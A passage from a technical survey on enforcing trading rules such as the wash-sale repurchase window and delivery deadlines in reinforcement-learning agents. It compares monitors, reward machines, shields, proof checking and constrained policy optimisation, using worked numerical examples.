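In the worst case, the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018, *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*), but this one grows only in proportion to the window. If the monitor counted steps, an agent that decides once a minute would still need about 8,190 countdown states. A monitor that counts dates needs 31, one more than in the daily version, because the rest of the sale day is also off limits.

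### The product MDP

The product MDP pairs the market state s with the monitor's state q. When the agent takes action a, the market moves to s′ with the same probability as before. The monitor then moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), where L is the labelling function and δ is the monitor's transition rule. In one formula:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

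The next state and reward now depend only on the current pair (s, q) and the action, so the Markov assumption holds. The penalty for buying inside the window, for example, can be computed from the current step without looking back at past trades. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore work on the product. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate Q(s, q, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a. After each step, it moves this estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, q′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. If the penalty for breaking the rule is $200 and later rewards don't matter, the estimate for buying in the opening example approaches $50 when the count is 0 and −$150 when the count is 19, its value twelve days after a loss sale.

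*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy on a product of this kind if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof is for Q-learning with a table of values, but most trading agents use neural networks.

The developer can run the monitor alongside the simulator and add its state to the policy's input, without constructing the product explicitly. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) add the state as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current state. They tested this on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards, training agents with and without the monitor's state to keep violations under a limit. They report that the agents with the extra input were strictly better in 6 of 12 environments. That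 count is correct for violations accumulated over training, but their figures show only 4 for violations at the end of training.

Those experiments are also weak evidence for rules about the past, because the monitor's state encoded how close the robot was to a hazard, which the robot's sensors already measured. The rules in the Atari experiments did depend on history. One forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row, and in the game Breakout, violations fell from 13.6 to 0.45 per 100 steps. But the comparison agent had neither the monitor's state nor a penalty for violations, so the penalty alone may explain much of the drop.

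### How the state grows

A monitor for one security needs 31 states, for counts from 0 to 30, plus the violation state. With two securities, the agent may have twelve days left on one and none on the other, so a joint monitor needs a state for each of the 31² = 961 combinations. For n securities it needs 31ⁿ, or about 820 trillion for ten securities.

With separate counters, the developer doesn't have to build this machine. Ten counters have only 310 states in total, and the policy receives ten extra numbers. But the agent can still face any of the 820 trillion combinations, and a table-based learner would need entries for all of them. In practice the policy has to generalise, for instance by treating a count of 17 much like a count of 18, which neural networks can do. The developer usually can't train a separate policy for each security either, because all purchases draw on the same cash.

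The timed reward machines of Roy and colleagues replace countdown states with clocks. The repurchase rule needs one clock, which restarts at each loss sale, and a test of whether it shows 30 or less. This makes the machine tiny, but the product still contains every combination of clock values. To speed up learning, the algorithm computes what each real step would have led to from nearby clock values, typically less than 5 away. This suits trading because the count has no effect on prices, so one day's price change at a count of 12 is as informative about counts of 10 or 14. Roy and colleagues found consistently higher returns with this technique, but they tested it on benchmarks such as a simulated taxi rather than on a market.

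Some rules need more than one clock per security. For example, each failed delivery has its own deadline, so the monitor needs a clock for every open failure. The monitors that Bozkurt and colleagues build for signal temporal logic can track these deadlines because they keep a list of automaton states, each with its own clock value.

Tracking lots adds still more to the state. The backward half of the repurchase rule forbids selling a lot at a loss while the agent holds another lot bought in the past 30 days. If the agent buys at most once a day, it could hold any of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations of recent lots. Always selling the oldest shares first, the US tax default when a taxpayer doesn't specify which shares they are selling, greatly reduces this number. The newest lot is then always sold last, so the monitor only needs that lot's age and whether the agent holds more than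 one lot.

The agent also needs to know what each lot cost. Suppose it holds 200 shares in two lots of 100, one with a tax cost of $40 a share and the other $50, and the price is now $42. If the $40 lot is older, selling 100 shares makes a gain of $2 a share. If the $50 lot is older, the same order makes a loss of $8 a share and opens a repurchase window. Prices, total holdings and the count are the same in both cases, so the labelling function cannot compute SellAtLoss from them.

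A finite-state machine can't store arbitrary prices, so this information belongs in a ledger with the date, size and tax cost of each lot. Strictly, the policy needs the whole ledger as input, because a large sale can use up the oldest lot and draw on later ones. Passing only the oldest few lots might be good enough, but the product would then be only approximately Markov.

### Turning the monitor's state into a reward

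Adding the monitor's state to the input lets the agent distinguish the two cases, but gives it no incentive to follow the rule. A shield would block the purchase, while the alternatives here change the reward.

A reward machine is a finite-state machine with a reward on each transition. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines it by its states, its propositions, and two functions that give the next state and the reward. For the repurchase rule, the machine could give the agent its trading profit as a reward at every step and subtract $200 whenever the agent buys inside the window. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each state as encoding the agent's progress towards its goal. That description fits multi-stage tasks better than prohibitions, where there is no goal to progress towards and the machine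 only determines when a penalty is due.

A restraining bolt keeps the rule in a module separate from the agent. In the version by De Giacomo and colleagues, the bolt has its own sensors, gives the agent extra reward for satisfying a formula, and passes it the automaton's state but not the facts behind that state. In Breakout, for example, the agent saw only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt tracked which bricks remained. The agent still learned to clear the columns from left to right. The researchers chose training times long enough to guarantee a compliant policy, so the experiments show that agents can learn such rules but not how reliably.

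This division would suit a trading firm. The compliance department could keep the tax records and other accounts' trades, and give the agent only the countdown. However, the proof that the agent can still learn an optimal policy assumes that the hidden facts don't improve predictions of the next step once the agent's own features and the automaton's state are known. This assumption can easily fail in a market. For example, the firm might see a waiting buy order from another account that the agent cannot see. Selling at a loss is much riskier while that order is open, but the agent's input is the same either way. Anything that helps predict a breach should therefore also be in the agent's state.

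Neufeld and colleagues found a different problem: rewarding compliance can teach an agent to stall. A conditional rule counts as satisfied whenever nothing has triggered it, so the bolt gives a reward at every step without a breach. In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it sells, and must not cut wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, the compliance reward has to exceed 103.1 or the merchant will do better by cutting wood, but it has to stay below 60.0 or the merchant will do better by loitering in a dangerous area to collect more rewards. No reward satisfies both conditions. In trading, this matters when the agent can influence the length of the episode. For example, an agent whose episode ends once it has sold a position could keep the last share to go on collecting the compliance reward.

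They penalise violations instead. For the repurchase rule, the penalty would apply whenever the trace satisfies the negated formula, F(SellAtLoss ∧ F[0,30] Buy). For rules that apply over a period, they also return the automaton to the state it was in just before the violation. If the monitor stayed in the violation state, the agent would either be penalised again at every step or, with a one-off penalty, be able to keep buying without further penalty. A countdown needs a small correction after this reset, because a day has still passed. After the purchase on day 41 in the trace above, the count should continue at 14, not return to 15.

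Neufeld and colleagues tested these ideas in a small game in which a merchant collects goods on the way to a market. One set of rules penalized the merchant 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not giving up its goods when attacked there. The merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, it gave up its goods there and then went around the second area, although the route through it offered more resources. They say that without the reset, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it had already incurred the penalty. Under another rule, which set a deadline, it took a shorter and less profitable route to reach the market before sunset. The evidence is limited to the routes learned in this one game, and they set the penalties by trial and error.

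A penalty deters a breach only if it exceeds the profit from the breach. With a $200 penalty, an agent still gains from a forbidden purchase that earns $500. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes other work by Neufeld that avoids this. The agent estimates expected reward and expected violations separately, then picks the action with the highest expected reward from those with the fewest expected violations, so no profit can outweigh an expected breach. However, an agent that underestimates violations can still rank a forbidden purchase as safe.

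A penalty that arrives only when the agent breaks a rule also gives it little to learn from. The quantitative monitors of Adalat and Belardinelli instead give a reward at every step, based on how well the trace so far satisfies the formula. They do this with registers that store running values, such as the smallest margin so far, and the number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the size of the formula. These monitors achieved higher task completion than yes-or-no monitors in 11 of 12 simulated environments. The difference was 95% against 5% in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, but only one or two percentage points in most of the grid worlds. Hand-written rewards still did better than the quantitative monitors in 9 of the 12 environments. This approach would probably help more with a participation cap, which has a natural margin, than with the repurchase rule,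 which is built from yes-or-no facts.

Their treatment of safety rules is almost the opposite of Neufeld's. After a violation, the monitor keeps the reward at zero or below for the rest of the episode. This is a strong deterrent, but a breach on day 3 of a 250-day episode would leave 247 days in which the agent has nothing to gain from trading well or obeying the rule. For long trading episodes, the reset seems better.

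Quint and colleagues make the penalty denser without changing which policy is best. They subtract reward when the agent moves to a monitor state that tends to lead to a violation soon, and add it back when the agent moves away. If each state's risk is a number between 0 and 1, a sale at a loss that raises the risk from 0.06 to 0.50 reduces the reward by 0.44. The agent gets this back (ignoring discounting) once the window closes without a purchase. In the robot experiments, this method helped only when the penalties were small.

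### Late fills and hidden trades

All of this assumes the monitor's state is correct. Suppose a sell order fills at a loss at 10:00:00, but the report arrives three seconds later. If the agent sends a buy order in between, the monitor's count is still 0, and the agent breaks the rule while following its trained policy. A cautious agent treats every open sell order that could fill at a loss as if it already had, and stops buying until the exchange confirms otherwise, but it then misses some legal purchases.

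Late reports can also hide a breach permanently. Suppose the agent sells at a loss on day 10 and buys on day 11, but the report of the sale arrives on day 12. A monitor that processes events in order of arrival handles the purchase while idle, then starts a countdown when the sale is reported, so it never enters the violation state. Even without the purchase, the count would be wrong, at 30 after day 12 when it should be 28. The monitor therefore needs to store recent events with their timestamps and recompute its state whenever a late report arrives, which corrects the record but can't undo the purchase.

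When the agent is unsure of the true state, it can keep a probability for each possible state. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) takes a similar approach, with probabilities for whether each atomic proposition is true. If there is a 30% chance that a loss sale has filled, the agent assigns 0.7 to a count of 0 and 0.3 to a count of 30. If it acted only on the most likely count, it would buy, and would break the rule 30% of the time. The agent also has to avoid treating repeated checks of the same order as independent. If it made that mistake over three checks, it would put the chance of a fill at 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, despite having learned nothing new. The 2022 method would need to be extended for trading, because Buy and SellAtLoss can change at every step and the paper leaves propositions that change over time to future work.

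*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes how an agent can learn what to keep track of, by searching for the machine whose states best predict the agent's future observations. For the repurchase rule, this would probably fail unless those observations included the penalty, because an old loss sale has almost no effect on later prices. The machine's size is another obstacle, since the rule needs over thirty states and, in the 2022 work, inferring machines with more than seven took unreasonably long. Writing this monitor by hand is far easier because the rule is already known. The hard part is getting complete and timely records of the trades, including those in other accounts.

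## Shielding, or stopping a forbidden order before it is sent

A penalty deters a breach only if it is larger than the profit from that breach. A shield instead blocks or replaces any action after which the agent could no longer be certain of avoiding a violation, however profitable that action would be. Unlike a gate, a shield can also stop an order that breaks no rule today but would leave the agent with no compliant action next week.

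Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, meaning programs and circuits that respond continuously to their inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning, and later methods build on its construction.

### Computing the permitted actions

Building a shield requires a monitor for the rule and a model of the environment. The model is another finite-state machine, which describes what can happen after each action. It can be far cruder than the market because it only has to list the possible outcomes, without their probabilities. For a trading agent, it might specify that the price moves by at most 10% a day and that an open limit order may fill at any step.

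Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two machines into a game. In each turn, an opponent picks any observation that the model allows, such as a price fall or a fill, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the monitor ever enters its violation state. Planning against an opponent covers the worst case, although real markets are not designed to make the agent break rules.

To solve the game, a program starts with every state in which the agent has not yet broken the rule. It deletes any state where the opponent has a move that leaves the agent no action leading to a state still on the list. Each deletion can expose others, so the program repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can keep complying whatever the market does. If the game is in state g and the agent has just observed l, the shield permits the actions

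{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ(g, l, a) is the next state of the game.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. A valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second while it is open, and after each switch it must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The three-second rule resembles a repurchase window, since one action restricts later ones. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow could add 6 litres. The program derived the 93-litre limit, which was not written into the rules, and built the shield in less than a second.

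For the repurchase rule, the same calculation would account for waiting buy orders, which a developer might forget. Suppose the agent is about to sell at a loss while it has a buy order in the book, and the model allows that order to fill before a cancellation arrives. After the sale, the opponent could fill the order and break the rule. The sale therefore leads out of W, and the shield blocks it. The developer does not need a separate formula requiring the agent to cancel its buy orders first.

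### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, however badly it has learned. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, no later action could then rule out a violation.

Both results depend on the model covering everything the market can do. Say the model limits price moves to 10% a day and a share falls 15% overnight. The agent only has to comply in markets that fit the model, so the game then counts as won and the shield permits every action from that point on. A firm should therefore halt the agent whenever an observation falls outside the model. Both results also require the agent to start inside W and the labelling function to be correct.

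A model broad enough to be safe can make the shield very strict. In the earlier example, an agent with 100 older shares bought 100 more on 1 March, and a price fall then forced it to choose between a house rule on losses and the wash-sale rule. If the agent always sells its oldest shares first, a shield would block the March purchase, but it would also block every similar purchase, even in a rising market, because the price can always fall in the model.

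A shield can also be too large to build. The computation required depends on the rule and the crude model rather than on the full market or the neural network, but the countdowns for ten securities still have about 820 trillion combinations, far too many for a program to list. A developer could instead build one shield per security, but the separate shields might permit actions that conflict. If two close-outs cost $60,000 each and the firm has $100,000 in cash, the firm can afford either one but not both, and neither shield would detect the shortfall.

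### Deadlines and missing liquidity

If orders fill immediately, a shield for the repurchase rule allows the same orders as a gate, since the agent can always comply by not buying. Rules with deadlines are different because the agent can break them by waiting.

Suppose a market maker sells shares on Monday and has still not delivered 500 of them on Tuesday. Rule 204 gives it until Friday morning, so it can buy on Wednesday and Thursday. Nobody will lend it the shares, and on the quietest days in the model, a participation cap limits it to buying 300. Working backwards from the deadline gives the winning region. With one day left, the market maker can be sure of closing out a failure of up to 300 shares, and with two days left, up to 600. On Wednesday morning it needs 500, so it is still inside the region.

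A gate would let the agent buy nothing on Wednesday, because no deadline has passed. If Thursday is then quiet, the agent cannot comply with both rules, because buying 300 shares leaves part of the failure open and buying 500 breaks the cap. A shield would require the agent to buy at least 200 shares on Wednesday, so that at most 300 remain.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses a similar calculation for simulated robots that must reach moving targets on time. The method subtracts the time a robot would need in the worst case from the time left, and corrects the robot's movement so that the difference never falls below zero. For the close-out, the difference on Wednesday morning is 2 − 500/300, or about 0.33 days. After a day without purchases, it is 1 − 500/300, or about −0.67 days.

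Their worst case is finite because the targets and any disturbances have known speed limits, but liquidity has no guaranteed minimum. If the model includes days on which nobody sells, an agent with an open failure to deliver is always outside the winning region, so the shield has to act earlier and block any sale that the firm might fail to deliver. In practice, the agent could then sell only shares that the firm already holds or has borrowed.

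### Masking, replacement and projection

With masking, the agent receives a list of permitted actions and picks one of them. Suppose a policy gives buying a probability of 0.6, waiting 0.3 and selling 0.1, and the shield rules out buying. The usual method sets the probability of buying to 0 and rescales waiting to 0.75 and selling to 0.25. The agent then sells 25% of the time instead of 10%, even though the rule only restricts buying.

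With replacement, the agent proposes an action and the shield substitutes another if the proposal is not permitted. For a blocked purchase, the natural substitute is to wait. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests substituting a fixed safe action, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent estimates to be best.

Orders also have sizes, so a shield can project a forbidden order to the nearest permitted one. If a participation cap leaves room for 1,111 shares and the agent tries to buy 2,000, it buys 1,111. Yüksel and colleagues do something similar when they add a correction to the robot's chosen movement. (The word "projection" has another meaning in this literature. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use it for the rescaling of probabilities described above.)

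With masking, the agent never tries a forbidden action, so it learns nothing about how such actions would turn out. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the environment and the shield together form a product MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges, as long as the agent's input includes the shield's state. With replacement, the shield must also choose the substitute action by a fixed rule, or the agent's environment would keep changing as it learns.

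When the shield replaces a proposed purchase with waiting, the learning algorithm can either assign the resulting reward to the proposal or penalise the proposal. Without a penalty, the agent may keep proposing forbidden purchases, because the shield prevents them from doing any harm. A penalty discourages these proposals but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be free of them, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

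The penalty can also make the agent perform worse. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. Some agents submitted three ranked actions, and the shield took the first safe one. Only the agent that submitted ranked actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best route.

Projection makes it hard for the agent to learn the right size. Attempts to buy 1,200 and 5,000 shares both end in a purchase of 1,111 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show that the larger order was much further from the limit. A small penalty on the size of the correction would help, but it would also change what the agent is trying to maximise.

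Alshiekh and colleagues' shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all their tests, which also included a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. These results probably understate how much shielding would reduce a trading agent's reward. Crashing already lowered the car's reward, so the shield only kept it from actions that were bad anyway, whereas a trading rule can forbid the most profitable action available.

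### A four-day example

An agent holds one share that it bought long ago for 10. Over the next four days, the price is 8, 7, 9 and 12. The agent may hold at most one share and must end day 4 with none. If it sells at a loss, it may not buy for the next two days.

| Policy | Day 1 (8) | Day 2 (7) | Day 3 (9) | Day 4 (12) | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without the rule | sell | buy | hold | sell | +3 |
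| Same policy, gate added later | sell | purchase blocked | no share | no share | −2 |
| Trained with the rule | hold | hold | hold | sell | +2 |

Without the rule, the best plan is to sell at 8, buy back at 7 and sell at 12. The agent loses 2 on the old share and makes 5 on the new one, for a total of +3. If the firm adds a gate to this policy after training, the agent still sells at 8, but the gate blocks the purchase on day 2 and would block one on day 3. The window has closed by day 4, but the agent has to end that day with no shares, so it finishes with −2. An agent trained with the rule in place learns that selling on day 1 leads to −2, so it keeps the share and sells at 12, for +2.

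The rule itself therefore lowers the best possible result by 1. The gated policy loses another 4 because it learned to trade in a market where it could always buy back.

Using a shield instead of a gate would not recover those 4 points if the firm still added it after training. The shield looks ahead only to check compliance, so it permits the sale at 8, which breaks no rule and lets the agent comply afterwards by waiting. Alshiekh and colleagues consider it a big advantage that a shield can replace forbidden actions even when the policy is already trained. Their guarantee still holds in that case, but the policy may perform badly. A trading agent should therefore train with the same shield it will have in use. In a simulator, this matters more than preventing breaches during training, because those breaches harm nobody.

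The example is easier than real trading because the prices are the same in every run, so the agent can memorise that holding pays. A real agent would have to weigh the loss it expects to avoid by selling against the gains it might miss while it cannot buy.

### Shields that accept some risk

A worst-case shield blocks any action that has any chance of leading to a violation. Newer shields are instead designed to keep the probability of a violation below a limit. Borjigin and He have built a shielded agent for executing trades, but the general methods published in 2026 have mostly been demonstrated on grid worlds, simulated robots and standard benchmarks, and none of their reported tests took place in a market.

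The simplest approach limits the risk of each action. Pranger and Könighofer define an action's risk as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. A 5% limit would allow the March purchase if it had a 3% chance of ending in a conflict between the two rules. But an agent that takes an independent 5% risk every month has a 46% chance of at least one violation within a year.

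Heck and colleagues make a similar criticism of an established probabilistic shield that judges each action separately. They prove that no shield of the kind they study can both guarantee an overall limit and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it.

Their proof can be adapted to trading. Suppose the agent may break a rule at most 50% of the time. Half of all days open high and half open low, and on either kind of day the agent can place an order that is certain to break the rule. A policy that places the order only on high days, or only on low days, breaks the rule half the time, which is within the limit. A policy that places it on both always breaks the rule. On a high day, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on a low day. If it permits the order on both kinds of day, it cannot guarantee the limit, and if it blocks the order on either, it interferes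 with an acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. One shield assumes the agent would behave as dangerously as possible on every path the shield doesn't observe. In their experiments, it permitted no more than a classical shield. Another assumes the safest possible behaviour on those paths. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. They also build shields step by step from logs of past situations and actions. These shields keep the full guarantee and become more permissive as the log grows, though they can need a very large one.

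Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dilemma by making the agent commit in advance. The agent starts with a violation budget, say 5%. Each time it acts, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these, weighted by probability, may not exceed its current budget. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, the agent could assign 2% to a rise and 8% to a fall. In the example with high and low days, to break the rule only on high days, the agent would assign 100% to high days and 0% to low days.

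They prove that the shield permits every policy that stays within the limit and no others. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' result because the agent now supplies the missing information about what it would do on other paths.

The shield restricts probabilities rather than single actions. With a budget of 5%, it could allow an order that carries a 10% risk if the agent places that order only half the time and otherwise does something with no risk. *SC2*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, extends this approach to nested requirements, such as "with 99% probability, the agent always stays in states from which it has at least a 95% chance of never missing a deadline". They report that their method is safe throughout training and still finds the best of the safe policies.

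The acceptable risk depends on the rule. A 5% chance of triggering section 1091 may be reasonable, since the usual consequence is a postponed deduction. A firm would find it much harder to defend allowing a 5% chance of a wash trade.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Enforcing a limit on risk requires probabilities, and the true ones are unknown for a market. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each probability from data and then plan for the worst values in those ranges. The limit holds if the ranges contain the true values, which is guaranteed only at a confidence level chosen beforehand. In their experiments, risk stayed within the limit with these shields, and the agent's returns improved as the number of samples grew. Shields that used a single best estimate of each probability could exceed the limit.

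Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update the ranges while the agent learns. They assume that the developer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In their example, an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it can stop the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range. In trading, this would be a bigger problem for fills than for prices, because the agent can observe prices without trading but has to place orders to learn how often they fill.

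The amount of data needed may be a bigger obstacle. Brorholt and colleagues calculate some of their ranges with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) after n independent observations, where δ is the chance that the range misses the true value. Suppose a dangerous price move has occurred on 3% of days and the limit is 5%. With δ = 0.05, shrinking the margin to the 2 percentage points between them takes about 4,600 observations, or 18 years of trading days. A full model needs still more data, because Brorholt and colleagues divide δ among all its transitions. The calculation also assumes that the probability stayed the same for those 18 years, which is unlikely in most markets.

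*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. Before each action, the shield estimates the risk of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup permanently. If the risk is too high, the backup acts instead. For the repurchase rule, the backup could simply stop buying and cancel open buy orders, but for a failed delivery it would have to start buying the missing shares.

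The backup gives a violation the same weight whenever it occurs. This matters for long windows because a discount factor of 0.99 would give a violation 200 days away only 13% of the weight of an immediate one.

Goodall and Belardinelli keep the total risk under a limit by giving each step its own allowance. A limit of 5% over a 250-day episode allows 0.02% per day if the developer divides it equally. This method is simpler than the violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues but stricter, since it would block an order with a 1% risk on the last day even if the agent had taken no risk until then.

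The strength of their guarantee depends on what the developer knows:

- **Exact probabilities.** The limit holds from the start of training, provided the backup is safe enough in every starting state.
- **A model learned from data.** The guarantee is statistical.
- **No model.** The risk estimates converge to the right values, but may be wrong early in training.

In small environments with tables of values, the results matched the theory. For larger environments, they built a version on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural model of its environment. This version reliably reduced violations while still earning good returns, but it has a guarantee only if the neural model's predictions are well calibrated. A trading agent's environment would most likely be one of the larger ones, where the method has been shown to reduce violations but not to eliminate them.

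### Tools for building a shield

Pranger and Könighofer present TempestPy, a library that connects a model checker (a program that calculates the probability of satisfying a formula) to training code that uses Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning environments. Until recently, developers who wanted to try a shield had to make this connection by hand. The developer supplies a model, a formula and a risk limit, and the library returns either a mask of permitted actions or a replacement for the agent's choice. It comes with MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with random events and other moving agents, and writes the models for these worlds automatically.

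For a market, the developer would have to write the model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, and a function that maps market data to the model's states. This is the hard part, and the library doesn't automate it. But the library can treat other participants as opponents who make the worst possible moves, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how they behave.

The developer also has to choose how many steps ahead the model checker searches. The paper's example code uses 15 steps and a limit of 5%. With daily steps, 15 would be too few for the repurchase rule, because a March purchase that leads to a conflict on day 20 would appear to carry no risk.

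When no action is within the limit, TempestPy permits the action with the lowest risk, and Brorholt and colleagues permit actions with risk close to the lowest. This keeps a robot moving, but in trading the lowest risk might be 60%. A firm would probably want the agent to alert a person then, while there may still be time to borrow shares or ask for more.

### Checking each order with a proof

Rashie proposes to stop forbidden orders with mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. An AI system first translates the firm's written policies into Lean. When the trading agent proposes an order, the software writes a Lean statement that the order satisfies the policies, and sends the order only if the kernel accepts a proof of that statement.

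Rashie puts the time per check at about 5 microseconds, but that figure comes from Amazon's testing of Cedar, a language for access permissions, and the paper reports no test with trading orders. A valid proof shows only that an order satisfies the Lean version of a policy. Rashie identifies the translation into Lean as the system's main vulnerability, because the kernel will approve an order that breaches the policy if the translation has matched a restricted action to a permitted one.

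As described, the system is a gate that compares a single order with current figures such as available capital, and the first stage of the rollout plan is explicitly "stateless". A stateless check would let an agent buy back a share it sold at a loss the day before. The developer could fix this by making the check require a proof that the monitor's count is 0 before it allows a purchase.

This would account for past trades but not future ones. In the close-out example, an agent that waits on Wednesday sends no order, so the system has no order to check and nothing makes the agent buy. The system also blocks any order that it cannot prove compliant. This is cautious when the rule is a prohibition, but it could block a purchase the firm needs to meet its deadline.

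Lean might be more useful for checking the shield itself. A developer could prove once that, from every state in the winning region, the agent has an action that keeps it there whatever the modelled market does. At each step, the software would then only have to look up whether the proposed order keeps the agent in the region. The proof would rule out mistakes in the program that computed the shield, but not mistakes in the market model.

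## Constrained policy optimisation, or limiting expected violations

A shield requires a model of what the market can do and can be too large to compute. Constrained policy optimisation avoids both problems. The developer counts violations in a simulator and trains the policy to earn as much as possible while keeping the average count under a limit. This requires only small changes to a standard training program, but it does not block forbidden orders.

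### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP has a cost as well as a reward. Training looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode, and d is a limit the firm chooses. For a trading rule, the monitor can supply the cost, which is 1 when the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The policy still needs the monitor's state as an input. An agent with several rules can have a separate cost and limit for each.

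The meaning of d depends on what the monitor does after a breach. If it stays in its violation state and records at most one violation per episode, C(π) is the probability of at least one breach, and a limit of 0.05 allows up to a 5% chance of a breach per episode. If the monitor returns to its countdown after each breach, as Neufeld and colleagues recommend, C(π) is the expected number of breaches.

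*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) discounts the cost in the same way as the reward, as is common in this field. For a trading rule, an undiscounted count of breaches is better, because a breach in December is as serious as one in January.

### From the limit to the multiplier

Standard training algorithms maximise a single number, so the limit has to become part of the objective. The usual way is to form the Lagrangian:

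L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier, the weight on violations. For each policy, λ is chosen to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, C(π) − d is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy respects the limit, the minimum of L is J(π), reached at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the best policy within the limit.

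In practice, the algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy, using r − λc as the reward at each step, where c is the cost.
2. Hold the policy fixed and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the rule more often than allowed and falls when violations are below the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violations.

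In the four-day example, the best unrestricted policy returned 3 with one violation, and the best rule-abiding policy returned 2 with none. With a penalty of λ per violation, the unrestricted policy is worth 3 − λ and the rule-abiding one is still worth 2, leaving out the term λd, which is the same for both. The rule-abiding policy therefore scores higher in training only if λ exceeds 1, the extra profit from the breach.

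Suppose d = 0.5, η = 0.4 and λ starts at 0.5, and the agent switches completely to whichever policy is worth more.

| Round | λ | Policy chosen | Violations | Next λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | returns 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | returns 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | returns 3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | returns 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | returns 3 | 1 | 1.1 |

From round 3 onwards, the agent switches policy every round. Its violations average 0.5 over many rounds, which meets the limit exactly. But a firm usually deploys one policy, and if training stops after round 5, the deployed policy breaks the rule in every episode.

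A neural network changes more gradually, but this causes a lag. The multiplier starts low, so violations continue for a while. By the time the policy responds, the multiplier may have risen too far, making the agent too cautious until the multiplier falls again. Belouadah and colleagues describe this as a well-known weakness of the method.

Finding the best λ exactly in each round would make the swings worse. With the policy fixed, L is a straight line in λ, so its minimum is either at 0 or at the highest value the developer allows. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bang-bang" response and proposes a different objective for λ, under which the best value can lie between those two extremes.

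A fixed penalty, such as the $200 in the earlier example, is a multiplier that somebody chose by hand. It cannot oscillate, so a firm that wants no breaches and knows the most that a breach can earn may be better off with one. The difficulty is that this maximum is rarely known. As Belouadah and colleagues note, a badly chosen penalty leads either to persistent violations or to an agent that is too cautious, and a very large one can amplify errors in the training signal. (A penalty can also depend on how nearly an order breaks a rule, which is the idea behind penalties computed from soft truth values.)

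### What an average limit permits

With d = 0.5, the best solution in the four-day example is a mixture of the two policies, in which the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to decide which one to follow. The average return is 2.5 and the average number of violations is 0.5, so the mixture meets the limit and earns more than the rule-abiding policy. However, it breaks the rule in half of all episodes. This might be acceptable for a soft target, such as keeping trading costs low on average. It makes little sense for a prohibition, because a firm cannot justify a wash trade by having made none on other days.

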